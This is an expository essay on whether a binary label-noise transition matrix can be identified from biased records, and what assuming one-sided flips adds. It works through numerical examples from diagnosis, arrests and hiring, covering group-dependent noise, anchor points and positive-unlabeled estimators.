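# Can a Label-Corruption Matrix Be Estimated from Biased Data, and What Does Assuming One-Sided Flips Add?

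## How mislabelled data are described

Label noise is a mismatch between the label a dataset gives a case and the truth about that case. Each case has a label and features, such as age, symptoms or work history. Training a classifier means using past cases to find the rule that best predicts the label from the features. If the labels are wrong, the rule will predict the recorded label, which may differ from the truth.

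Write Y for the true label, the fact of interest, and Ỹ for the observed label, which is whatever the record holds. Both take the value 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), and "positive" means only that the thing in question is present. Some examples:

- Offences and arrests: courts want to know who will commit another offence, but their data contain only rearrests.
- Disease and diagnosis: a patient can have a condition that no doctor has written down.
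- Merit and rating: a program that scores résumés may learn from the past scores of a biased hiring manager.

Label errors often fall unevenly across groups. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) studies risk assessment tools such as COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing differences matter much less. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) cites an estimate that doctors diagnose only about 25% of true cases of intimate partner violence, a share that varies across racial groups.

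An auditor can easily be misled by testing a classifier against labels from the same source as its training labels. In an experiment on celebrity portraits, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) raised label corruption from 50% to 75%. The performance gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but widened from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean ones.

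### Two flip rates

The noise transition matrix, also called the corruption kernel, is the table of probabilities of each observed label given each true label. With two classes it looks like this:

| | Observed positive (Ỹ = 1) | Observed negative (Ỹ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (Y = 1) | 1 − ρ₊ | ρ₊ |
| True negative (Y = 0) | ρ₋ | 1 − ρ₋ |

Each row adds up to 1, so two numbers fill the whole table. The missed-positive rate, ρ₊, is the probability that a true positive carries a negative record. The false-positive label rate, ρ₋, is the probability that a true negative carries a positive record. (Some authors put the true labels in the columns instead, among them de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*. The content is the same.)

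ρ₋ is easy to confuse with a classifier's false positive rate and with the share of positive records that are wrong. ρ₋ compares recorded labels with true labels, whereas a false positive rate compares predictions with labels. The share of positive records that are wrong depends on the base rate (the share of the group whose true label is positive) as well as on ρ₊ and ρ₋. If ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.1, 28% of the positive records are wrong at a base rate of 30%, and 76% are wrong at a base rate of 5%.

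### What the flip rates depend on

Symmetric noise is the simplest model, with a single flip rate for all labels. Class-dependent corruption allows two flip rates that depend only on the true label, so every true positive is equally likely to be recorded as negative. De Juan and colleagues call this the standard assumption in the field and report that it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary from case to case.

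Under group-dependent corruption, each protected group has its own ρ₊ and ρ₋. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives the example of a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. Under feature-dependent corruption, the rates can also vary with the person's other features. This is likely wherever people do the labelling, because annotators make more mistakes on cases that are harder to judge (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*).

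The literature describes label noise inconsistently. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) refers to symmetric, class-dependent and feature-dependent corruption as noise "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", respectively. For Menon and colleagues, "instance-dependent" noise depends on the features and not on the true label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) applies the same phrase to noise that depends on both. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) classify group-dependent noise as feature-dependent, on the ground that race is a feature.

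Group-dependent corruption is formally a kind of feature-dependent corruption, but it has far fewer unknowns. Two groups with their own pairs of flip rates have four unknown rates in total, whereas fully feature-dependent corruption has an unknown pair for every possible combination of features. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) apply a single matrix to everyone within a group, which makes class-dependent corruption the special case of one group.

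Assuming one-sided flips restricts the direction of the errors but leaves open what the error rates depend on. The usual form sets ρ₋ = 0, so true positives can be recorded as negative, but true negatives are never recorded as positive. Each of the opening examples has a paper that makes this assumption. For hiring, *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) models a labeller that gives negative labels to some deserving members of a disadvantaged group. The three papers differ in what they let the missed-positive rate depend on.

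| Source | True label | Observed label | What ρ₊ depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Stangl | Merit | Biased rating | Group: one rate for the disadvantaged group, zero for the other |
| Shanmugam and Pierson | Medical condition | Diagnosis | Group: one rate for each |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Reoffence | Rearrest | Group and any other feature |

The assumption is attractive because it removes one of the two unknowns and makes every positive record correct, although a negative record may still be wrong. It seems fairly natural for a condition that patients conceal. For arrests, it implies that nobody is arrested for an offence they did not commit. Fogliato and colleagues call it implausible in practice and say they use it to keep the exposition simple. Flips can also run in the other direction. In one hypothetical example from Wang and colleagues, all of a group's true positives are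 recorded correctly, but 70% of its true negatives are recorded as positive.

### From the truth to the record

Suppose that a person with certain features has some probability of being a true positive. Their observed-label probability, the chance that their record is positive, follows from the two flip rates. A positive record can arise in two ways: the person is a true positive and the record is right, or the person is a true negative and the record is wrong. Adding the two gives

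(1 − ρ₊) × true-label probability + ρ₋ × (1 − true-label probability),

and collecting terms gives the relation on which nearly everything else rests:

**observed-label probability = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × true-label probability**

The first term, ρ₋, is the lowest chance of a positive record, which applies to a person who is certainly negative. The factor in brackets is the slope, which gives how much the chance of a positive record changes with the chance of being truly positive. A person who is certainly positive has only a 1 − ρ₊ chance of a positive record.

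Suppose a clinic misses 40% of true cases (ρ₊ = 0.4) and wrongly diagnoses 10% of healthy patients (ρ₋ = 0.1). Of 100 patients whose symptoms imply a 70% chance of disease, 70 are ill, and 42 of those get a diagnosis. Of the 30 healthy patients, 3 also get one. The total is 45, which matches the formula (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45). Most of these patients are ill, but most have no diagnosis. A classifier that learned the probability of diagnosis exactly and flagged every patient above 50% would flag only those whose probability of disease exceeds 80%.

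The same relation holds for averages. With a base rate of 30%, the clinic's recorded rate would be 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 25%. If flips are one-sided, the floor is zero and the observed-label probability is (1 − ρ₊) times the true one, or 0.42 for the patients above.

Menon and colleagues prove that the relation also holds for feature-dependent corruption, with each person's own rates in place of the common ones. When corruption is class-dependent, the same two rates apply to everyone. The relation then has a fixed positive slope, which can compress the differences between people's true probabilities but cannot change their order.

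Group-dependent corruption can reverse the ranking of patients from different groups. Suppose the clinic's rates above apply to women, and it misses only 10% of true cases among men, with ρ₋ still at 0.1. A man with a 50% chance of disease then has an observed-label probability of 0.50, while a woman with a 70% chance has 0.45, so she is ranked lower even though she is more likely to have the disease. If 30% of each sex has the disease, the clinic will diagnose 34% of men and 25% of women, a gap caused entirely by its errors.

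### Why analysts want the matrix

An analyst who knows the flip rates can run the relation backwards:

**true-label probability = (observed-label probability − ρ₋) ÷ (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)**

For the women above, (0.45 − 0.1) ÷ 0.5 gives back 0.7. This calculation requires ρ₊ + ρ₋ to be below 1. If the rates add up to 1, the slope is zero and everyone has probability ρ₋ of being recorded as positive, whatever their true label, so the records hold no information about who is positive. If they add up to more than 1, the slope is negative, and people who are more likely to be positive are less likely to be recorded as positive. The literature generally excludes this last case by assumption.

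A slope close to zero is nearly as bad, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the observed-label probability. An error of one percentage point becomes two with a slope of 0.5 and ten with a slope of 0.1.

Errors in the matrix also distort the corrected values. If the analyst believes that ρ₊ is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, the woman's 0.7 comes out as 0.5. Using one matrix for two groups causes the same problem. With equal numbers of men and women, the clinic's overall missed-positive rate is 0.25, and correcting both groups with that rate gives base rates of about 37% for men and 23% for women. The true rate is 30% for both, so the correction leaves a false gap, which in this example is wider than the one in the raw records.

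The inverse matrix has uses beyond individual probabilities. Methods in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) use it to rewrite the training penalty so that, on average, the penalty computed from corrupted labels equals the one the true labels would have given. An alternative, forward correction, passes the classifier's predictions through the original matrix, without inverting it, and compares the result with the recorded labels. De Juan and colleagues list further uses, including fair classification from biased data.

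### Identification and estimation

Estimating a label-corruption matrix involves two separate difficulties. The economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished them in 1949, in a passage that *A general theory of identification* (2020) quotes. Some problems come from the variability of finite samples, and others from limits that apply "even from an infinite number of observations". The second kind are problems of identification. A quantity is identified if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, stresses that identification logically comes before estimation, because no estimator can converge to the true value of something that is not identified.

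The true-label probabilities can be identified when the label-corruption matrix is known, as *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains. When both are unknown, neither can be identified, because different combinations of the two can produce the same records. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an observed-label probability of 0.7 fits a certain positive with both flip rates at 0.3 as well as it fits a 70% chance of a positive with flip rates of 0.1 for positives and 0.233 for negatives.

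When the observed data and the stated assumptions don't determine a quantity uniquely, they may still limit it to an identified range, which contains all the values that fit both. More data of the same kind will locate the ends of this range more precisely, but only a further assumption or a new kind of data can reduce it to a single value.

Estimation concerns how closely a finite sample can approximate a quantity that is identified. Many estimators of the matrix need accurate estimates of the observed-label probability at single points in the feature space. De Juan and colleagues recall that in the worst case the error of such an estimate shrinks only as n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of cases, d the number of features and α a measure of how smoothly the probability varies. With ten features and α = 1, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. Their own method averages the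 observed labels over a region that holds at least a set share of the cases. Part of its error then falls at roughly 1/√n, so four times the data halves that part. The rest is a bias that vanishes only if the data contain cases whose true label is all but certain. This bias is an identification problem, so a larger sample does not remove it.

Even a perfect matrix does not guarantee a good classifier. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on standard image collections, using forward correction with the exact matrix. Accuracy rose to an early peak, where the correction did help, and then fell back to the level of training with no correction. They attribute the fall to the method's guarantee applying to the whole population, whereas a large network can memorise the wrong labels in its finite sample. Simpler models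 have less room to memorise, so the collapse may be milder for them, but results from a finite dataset can differ from what infinite data would give for any model.

Anyone correcting biased records first needs to know which assumption, added to the observed data, identifies the noise transition matrix or at least a range for it, and how much it helps to assume that the flips are one-sided. Either answer may change when each group has its own flip rates.

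## One observed label per person: which matrices fit the data

Most datasets hold one observed label per person and no way to check it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two explanations fit an observed-label probability of 0.7. In the first, the true label is certain to be positive, and positives are flipped 30% of the time. In the second, the true label is positive with probability 0.7, positives are flipped with probability ρ₊ = 0.1, and negatives are flipped with probability ρ₋ = 0.233. Correctly recorded positives then contribute 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and flipped negatives contribute 0.233 × 0.3 ≈ 0.07, which also gives 0.7.

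Every true-label probability from 0 to 1 can reproduce the 0.7, given a suitable pair of flip rates that add up to less than 1. For example, a true-label probability of 90% fits with ρ₊ = 0.222 and ρ₋ = 0, and a probability of 40% fits with ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.5.

### Flip rates that differ from person to person

When corruption depends on features, the same problem arises separately for each combination of features, and what the analyst learns about one combination does not constrain the matrix for another. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) and *MIND* (2026) both state that the feature-dependent matrix is not identifiable without further assumptions. *MIND* then assumes that each person's matrix is a weighted combination of a few basic matrices, and that for some people only one of these applies.

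*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires ρ₊ and ρ₋ to add up to less than 1 for each person separately, and gives the example of a blurry X-ray being easier to mislabel than a clear one. This requirement does not rule out either explanation of the 0.7, because their rates add up to 0.6 and 0.333.

If flips are one-sided, so that no true negative ever gets a positive record, a person's probability of being positive is at least their probability of having a positive record. The observed probability of 0.7 is then compatible with any true probability from 0.7 to 1. Anyone with more than a 50% chance of a positive record is therefore more likely to be positive than negative. The upper limit on the true probability is still 1 for any nonzero chance of a positive record.

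The data also don't show which of two people is more likely to have the condition. Suppose that two patients have observed-label probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If doctors never miss the condition in patients like the first but miss it 75% of the time in patients like the second, the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, reversing the order. Miss rates can differ between patients because, as Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, whether a sick person visits a doctor depends on their socioeconomic status and the severity of their symptoms. The title is the field's name for the one-sided case, in which researchers treat a negative record as unlabeled because it might belong to either class. Bekker and Davis also describe an assumption that makes it possible to recover the order but not the true probabilities. It holds that the less a positive case looks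 like one, the more likely the labeller is to miss it, as might happen with diseases that have few symptoms.

### One pair of rates for everyone

Class-dependent corruption applies the same ρ₊ and ρ₋ to everyone, so each person's observed-label probability now limits the rates for all the others. Call the lowest observed-label probability in the population the floor, m, and the highest the ceiling, M. A pair of flip rates fits the data if the formula from the previous section,

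true-label probability = (observed-label probability − ρ₋) ÷ (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

gives everyone a value between 0 and 1. Assume that ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1, so that the divisor is positive.

1. Nobody's true-label probability can be negative, so ρ₋ cannot exceed anyone's observed-label probability, including the lowest. Hence ρ₋ ≤ m. Put another way, even a certain negative gets a positive record at rate ρ₋, so nobody's chance of one can be smaller than that.
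2. Nobody's true-label probability can be above 1. Multiplying out, this means that nobody's observed-label probability can exceed 1 − ρ₊. Hence ρ₊ ≤ 1 − M. Even a certain positive gets a positive record only at rate 1 − ρ₊.
3. Any pair within both limits fits. It gives everyone a valid true-label probability, and flipping labels at those rates then returns exactly the observed-label probabilities the analyst started with.

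The identified range is therefore the rectangle of all pairs (ρ₋, ρ₊) with ρ₋ from 0 to m and ρ₊ from 0 to 1 − M. For instance, if observed-label probabilities run from 0.05 to 0.50, ρ₋ can be anything from 0 to 0.05 and ρ₊ anything from 0 to 0.50.

The assumption that the rates add up to less than 1 is used at the start, to make the divisor positive. Inside the rectangle it holds automatically, provided that people differ in their observed-label probabilities. Without it, a second solution would also fit, with positives and negatives swapped and most records wrong. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, use this swap to show that the solution is not unique even with infinite samples. They also describe the whole set of solutions, but in terms of the shares of positive and negative records that are wrong. On those axes the set is a four-sided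 figure less regular than the rectangle.

The same limits give a range for each person. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, prove that the true-label probability lies between

(observed-label probability − m) ÷ (1 − m) and observed-label probability ÷ M,

and that no narrower range follows from the data and their assumptions. The lower end corresponds to as many false positive records as possible and no missed positives, and the upper end to the reverse.

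Their assumptions are weaker than class-dependence. The flip rates may vary with most features, as long as one variable affects the true label but not the flip rates. Their example is a job-training programme with randomly assigned eligibility, which affects who takes part but is unlikely to affect how honestly people answer a survey about it. The analyst then takes the floor and ceiling over that variable's values, among otherwise similar people. The more the variable moves the recorded rate, the narrower the range. If it moves the rate from 0 to 1, there is no corruption and the range shrinks to a point.

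### What the records leave open

The rectangle always contains the corner where both rates are zero, so "no corruption" always fits and we cannot detect bias from the data alone. A ceiling of 0.50, for example, could mean that the labeller misses half of the true positives, or that the features never make anyone more than 50% likely to be positive. The data can still refute claims of too much corruption. The same ceiling rules out a labeller who misses 60% of positives, at least if the miss rate is the same for everyone.

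An audit that finds label errors without any checked labels must therefore rely on something else. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tested such an audit on the celebrity portraits. Eroding one group's outlines by 25% and then 50% raised the audit's estimated error rate for that group from 3.1% to 9.3% and 15.0%, while the estimate for the other group stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. The audit works only while the corrupted outlines remain distinguishable from what is in the picture, and the paper recommends treating its results as indicators of possible bias, not as estimates of the true error. I would not expect the result to carry over to hiring data, because a résumé does not determine merit in the way that a portrait largely determines where the outline should be.

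Some matrix with ρ₋ = 0 always fits the data, because ρ₋ = 0 is one edge of the rectangle. These data can therefore never refute one-sidedness, and even a perfect fit is no evidence for it. The same is true of ρ₊ = 0, where only true negatives flip. Evidence for one-sidedness has to come from elsewhere. For the US food stamp programme, Mondal and Wang cite one study in which between 23% and 50% of participants, depending on the survey, misreported their participation, and another that found little false reporting by non-participants.

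Comparing phone and in-person interviews could test the assumption that nobody falsely claims to have taken part. If that assumption holds and people answer more truthfully in person, in-person interviews should record at least as many participants as phone interviews. If they record fewer, at least one of the two assumptions is wrong.

More data of the same kind do not shrink the rectangle. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* explains that a model trained to learn the matrix and the true-label probabilities together is scored on their product, the observed-label probability. A larger sample brings the product closer to its correct value, but infinitely many pairs of matrix and probabilities still give that product. One wrong pair is a matrix with no corruption and a classifier that predicts the observed label. Testing on held-out records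 does not help, because every pair predicts them equally well.

The floor and ceiling are themselves hard to estimate. In one of Blanchard and colleagues' experiments, on handwritten digits with labels they had corrupted themselves, 31% of the fitted probabilities lay below the true floor and 7% above the true ceiling. An analyst who used the lowest and highest probabilities from such a model would set the floor too low and the ceiling too high, which would make the rectangle too small. The data would then seem to rule out corruption that had occurred.

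### What assuming one-sided flips adds

If ρ₋ = 0, the rectangle becomes a line segment, and the only unknown is ρ₊, which can be anything from 0 to 1 − M.

If flips are one-sided, observed-label probabilities within a group that shares one ρ₊ are proportional to the true ones, so the ratios between true probabilities are identified. If two people have observed-label probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, the first is four times as likely to be positive as the second, whatever ρ₊ is. Under two-sided flips, the ratio depends on ρ₋, and at ρ₋ = 0.05 it is 0.35 to 0.05, or seven to one. When flips are two-sided and their rates are unknown, the analyst can only order the true probabilities and compare the differences between them.

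Assuming one-sided flips doesn't determine the base rate. If ρ₊ is the share of positives recorded as negative, the recorded rate equals (1 − ρ₊) times the base rate, and the data determine only that product. A recorded rate of 15% could come from a base rate of 15% with no missed positives, 20% with a quarter missed, or 30% with half missed. Bekker and Davis similarly explain that a missing label can mean either that positives are rare or that labellers seldom record them.

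One-sidedness also lets an auditor estimate a classifier's recall, the share of all true positives that it flags, if every true positive in a group has the same chance of a positive record. The recorded positives are then a random sample of the true ones, so the share of them that the classifier flags estimates its recall. An auditor could therefore compare recall between two groups without knowing either group's base rate. The same data give only a range for precision, the share of flagged people who are truly positive. If 40% of the flagged people have positive records and the ceiling is 0.50, precision could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

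All of this fails if ρ₊ varies within the group. Even if ρ₊ is constant within each group, ratios between people in different groups are not identified, because each group's rate is a separate unknown.

### Two groups

Consider two groups with the following records.

| | Floor | Ceiling | Positive records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.05 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Group B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 15% |

If each group has its own pair of flip rates, the ceiling of 1.00 in group A means that ρ₊ must be zero there, while ρ₋ can be up to 0.05. The base rate in group A is 30% if ρ₋ is zero, and (0.30 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 = 26.3% if ρ₋ is 0.05.

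The data allow a much wider range of base rates for group B. The rate is lowest when false positive records are as common as possible and no positives are missed, which gives (0.15 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 = 10.5%. It is highest when half of the positives are missed and there are no false positive records, which gives 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 30%. Assuming one-sided flips raises the lower end to 15% and leaves the upper end at 30%.

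The table below gives the range of base rates under each set of assumptions.

| Flip rates | Direction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary with any feature | Either | Almost anything | Almost anything |
| Vary with any feature | One-sided | 30–100% | 15–100% |
| One pair per group | Either | 26.3–30% | 10.5–30% |
| One pair per group | One-sided | 30% | 15–30% |
| One pair for both groups | Either | 26.3–30% | 10.5–15% |
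| One pair for both groups | One-sided | 30% | 15% |

With one pair per group and flips in either direction, the data do not determine which group has the higher base rate. Group A's rate could be 19.5 points higher than group B's or 3.7 points lower. With one-sided flips, group A's rate is at least as high as group B's, but the gap could be anything from zero to the full 15 points in the records. An auditor's central question is how much of that 15-point difference the labelling produced, and the answer could be anything from all of it to none.

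The last two rows look the most informative but are the most dangerous. If both groups share one matrix, group A's ceiling of 1.00 also applies to group B and rules out any missed positives there. Suppose that the labeller misses half of group B's positives and that both groups have a base rate of 30%. An analyst who assumed a shared matrix and one-sided flips would wrongly conclude that the records were perfectly accurate and the 15-point gap was real. That answer is precise only because the analyst assumed a shared matrix, which is false in this example.

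### Narrowing the range with outside knowledge

Partial knowledge of the flip rates can narrow the range of possible base rates considerably. If an analyst has reason to believe that ρ₋ is at most 0.02 and ρ₊ at most 0.30 in group B, the formulas in Mondal and Wang narrow its base rate from 10.5–30% to 13.3–21.4%. Mondal and Wang also consider the weaker assumption that true negatives flip no more often than true positives. In group A, where no positives are missed, this assumption also rules out false positive records and fixes the base rate at 30%. In group B, it only raises the lower end of the range from 10.5% to 11.1%.

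A bolder approach is to assume a shape for the true-label probabilities. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, first show that class-dependent flip rates are not identified from the records alone. Replacing the true positives with a mixture of positives and a few negatives, then adjusting the flip rates to compensate, gives the same observed data. They then assume that the true labels follow a logistic model, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and prove that this identifies the matrix as long as no feature is redundant. Roughly, if group B's recorded rate levels off at 0.50 in the way that a logistic curve levels off at 1, the logistic assumption implies that the difference comes from missed positives. Without that assumption, group B's true rate could just as well level off at 0.50.

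Wrong assumptions can lead to large errors. Mondal and Wang simulated data in which both flip rates varied with a feature, and tested a 1998 method by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton that assumes constant rates and a particular bell-shaped distribution behind the curve. For a coefficient whose true value was 1.5, the typical error with 500 cases was 0.48 when the assumed distribution was right and 1.12 when it was wrong. With 2,000 cases, these errors fell to 0.24 and 0.44. For another coefficient, with a true value of −1.5, the error stayed at about 0.6 at every sample size even when the distribution was right, because the method still wrongly assumed constant rates.

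The most common way to pick a single point is to assume that some people's true labels are nearly certain. If some people are almost certainly positive and others almost certainly negative, the true rates lie at the corner of the rectangle with the most corruption, which would put group B's base rate at 22.2%. For one-sided flips, *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that the usual assumptions all imply that as many missing labels as possible are missed positives. This would put group B's base rate at 30%, the top of the range.

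## Anchor points: reading the matrix from near-certain cases

An anchor point is a case whose features leave no doubt about its true label, such as an X-ray with a fracture that anyone can see. Finding a positive anchor point would show that a ceiling of 0.50 comes from missed positives and not from uninformative features.

An example that is certain to be positive is labeled positive with probability 1 − ρ₊, and one that is certain to be negative is labeled positive with probability ρ₋. Each of these anchor points therefore gives one row of the noise transition matrix, or one column if the columns represent the true labels. If 60% of patients with an unmistakable fracture have a diagnosis on file, ρ₊ is 0.4.

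Analysts rarely know which cases are anchors, so the standard algorithm looks for them in the records. Liu and Tao (2016) and Patrini and colleagues (2017) developed it:

1. Train a classifier on the records to estimate everyone's observed-label probability.
2. Treat the person with the highest estimate as a certain positive. That estimate is 1 − ρ₊.
3. Treat the person with the lowest estimate as a certain negative. That estimate is ρ₋.

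Steps 2 and 3 work because class-dependent corruption preserves the order of people's true probabilities, as long as ρ₊ and ρ₋ sum to less than 1. Any certain positives in the data therefore have the highest observed-label probability. The algorithm always picks the highest corruption rates in the identified range.

This method is fragile because each flip rate depends on the estimate for a single person. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* shows that the problem is considerably worse when they learn from corrupted labels. If the true ceiling is 0.60 but the network gives one patient 0.95, the algorithm will return a missed-positive rate of 0.05 instead of 0.40. Patrini and colleagues suggested using the 97th percentile of the estimates instead of the maximum. This guards against a single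 extreme estimate, but it fails for rare conditions, because if 1% of people have a disease, the person at the 97th percentile is probably healthy.

### One-sided flips need only positive anchors

If flips are one-sided, true negatives never get a positive record, so ρ₋ is zero and the analyst needs neither step 3 nor negative anchors. The assumption does not help with ρ₊, which the analyst still reads from the ceiling.

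The two ways of determining ρ₋ can contradict each other. Suppose the floor is 0.05. An analyst who believes that some people are certainly negative must conclude that ρ₋ is 0.05, so flips are not one-sided. An analyst who believes in one-sided flips must conclude that even the least likely person has at least a 5% chance of being positive. The records fit both views, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how the labels were produced.

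The best-known estimator for the one-sided case comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They assume that every true positive has the same chance, 1 − ρ₊, of a positive record. Bekker and Davis attribute this assumption's popularity to convenience, because it lets analysts use ordinary classifiers with only minor changes. Under this assumption, a classifier trained to predict the record gives each person a score equal to (1 − ρ₊) times the probability that their true label is positive, so the analyst needs only the constant 1 − ρ₊ to recover that probability.

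Elkan and Noto offer three estimates of it, all from a held-out set of cases. One is the average score of the people with positive records, another is the sum of those scores divided by the sum of everyone's scores, and the third is the highest score. They recommend the average because it is far less sensitive to chance than a maximum. In their simulation of 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, 20% of the positives had a positive record. The average over just 20 recorded positives was 0.1928, compared with a true value of 0.2.

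The constant also gives the chance that a person with a negative record is truly positive:

ρ₊ ÷ (1 − ρ₊) × observed-label probability ÷ (1 − observed-label probability).

With ρ₊ = 0.4 and an observed-label probability of 0.42, a record labeled negative has a 48% chance of being truly positive. Elkan and Noto's second training method enters each such record twice, once as a positive weighted by its probability of being truly positive and once as a negative with the remaining weight.

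The average correctly estimates 1 − ρ₊ only if every recorded positive is an anchor, whereas the maximum needs just one. Elkan and Noto's proof sets the true-label probability of every recorded positive to 1 because each of them is in fact positive. But a person can have a disease without having symptoms that make it certain, so that probability can be below 1. The average therefore estimates (1 − ρ₊) times the average true-label probability among the positives.

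Suppose the missed-positive rate, ρ₊, is 0.4, and half of the true positives have unmistakable symptoms while the other half have symptoms that imply a 50% chance of disease. The recorded positives then have scores of 0.6 and 0.3 in equal numbers, so the average is 0.45 and the estimated missed-positive rate is 0.55. If the true base rate is 30%, the clinic records 18%, and the correction raises that to 40%. Using the maximum score, 0.6, instead of the average would give the right answer if the scores were accurate.

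Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, point out that the average requires that positives and negatives never share the same features. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) notes the same restriction, and in its experiments the average also became less accurate when some records were falsely labeled positive.

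Researchers still use the average score over known positives. *Predicting Scale-Up of Metal-Organic Framework Syntheses with Large Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a recipe for a porous crystal would work at larger scale, and a positive record is published evidence that it does. The average score over 38 known positives was 0.841, from which the paper concludes that about 16% of the scalable recipes remain hidden. Some of that 16% may be ordinary uncertainty, since the text of a scalable recipe may not make its scalability obvious. If each score were the exact probability that a recipe has a positive record, 16% would be an upper limit on the share of scalable recipes missed, apart from sampling error.

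### When the surest case is not certain

Without anchors, the maximum score gives a biased estimate of the flip rate even if the scores are accurate. Suppose that flips are one-sided, that the missed-positive rate ρ₊ is 0.25, and that the highest probability of being truly positive, given a case's features, is 0.8. The maximum score is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, so the method estimates a missed-positive rate of 0.40 instead of 0.25.

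The error carries over to everything computed from the rate. With a true base rate of 20%, the clinic would record 15%, and dividing by 0.60 would give 25%. Every corrected probability would be 1.25 times too high, so the patient most likely to be ill would get a probability of 1, and anyone whose true probability was above 40% would appear more likely ill than healthy. A larger sample would only bring the estimated missed-positive rate closer to 0.40. The mistake would not show up in the records, because they fit equally well with a 40% missed-positive rate and a patient who is certain to be ill.

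The same thing happens at both ends when flips are two-sided. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* shows that with false anchors, the algorithm returns the true matrix multiplied by a second matrix, which holds the true-label probabilities of the chosen cases. With two labels, if the case treated as a certain positive has a 0.8 probability of being positive and the case treated as a certain negative has a 0.1 probability, the correction turns a true probability p into (p − 0.1) ÷ 0.7. It raises 0.6 to 0.71 and lowers 0.3 slightly to 0.29, so the corrected probabilities are more extreme than the true ones.

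Small errors in the matrix can change a classification. In a five-class example from the same paper, a change to two entries, amounting to 2% of the matrix's total, moved a case from the fourth class to the third. The paper proposes starting with the matrix estimated from the false anchors and adjusting it while training the classifier. This helped in its experiments, but *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) notes that this method and others like it are not guaranteed to reach the true matrix.

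Without a positive anchor, the ceiling under class-dependent corruption can only fall short of 1 − ρ₊, so the method can overstate ρ₊ but not understate it. A group without anchors will therefore seem to have more missed positives than it does, which can distort comparisons between groups.

A second kind of error makes the estimate too low rather than too high. Anchors are by definition the easiest cases, and labellers make fewer mistakes on easy cases. If doctors miss 10% of unmistakable fractures but 50% of hairline ones, the anchors will give ρ₊ = 0.10 for all fractures. When the missed-positive rate varies in this way, the anchor estimate is no longer an upper limit on the overall rate.

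Whether anchors exist depends on the subject. People can be certain which digit a clear handwritten image shows, but they can't be certain from a defendant's file that the defendant will reoffend, or from a résumé that the applicant would do the job well.

### Irreducibility: the weakest version of the assumption

Mixture proportion estimation is a related problem with the same difficulty. The task is to estimate what fraction of a mixture one component makes up, given a sample from the mixture and a sample of that component. Label corruption with one-sided flips and a constant ρ₊ has this form. The population is a mixture of true positives and true negatives, the recorded positives are a random sample of the true positives, and the unknown fraction is the base rate. Dividing the recorded rate by the base rate gives 1 − ρ₊.

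The records put an upper limit on the base rate, the proportion of the population that is ill. Suppose that patients with a certain rash make up 3% of the population and 10% of the recorded positives. Then they also make up about 10% of the true positives. At most, all of them are ill, so the true positives make up no more than about 30% of the population. Repeating this calculation for every kind of patient and keeping the lowest result gives the largest base rate that fits the records.

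Any smaller base rate down to the recorded rate also fits, because some of the negatives might look exactly like positives. Blanchard and colleagues introduced a condition called irreducibility to exclude this possibility. It requires that no portion of the negatives have the same distribution as the positives. If it holds, the largest base rate that fits is the true one.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) proves that the true base rate divided by the largest base rate that fits the data equals the highest probability of a positive true label for anyone in the population. Irreducibility therefore holds exactly when that probability is 1 or some people's probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1. This is slightly weaker than requiring an anchor. For example, if the chance of disease rises along an S-shaped curve with symptom severity,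 nobody is certain to be ill, but irreducibility holds as long as severity has no upper limit.

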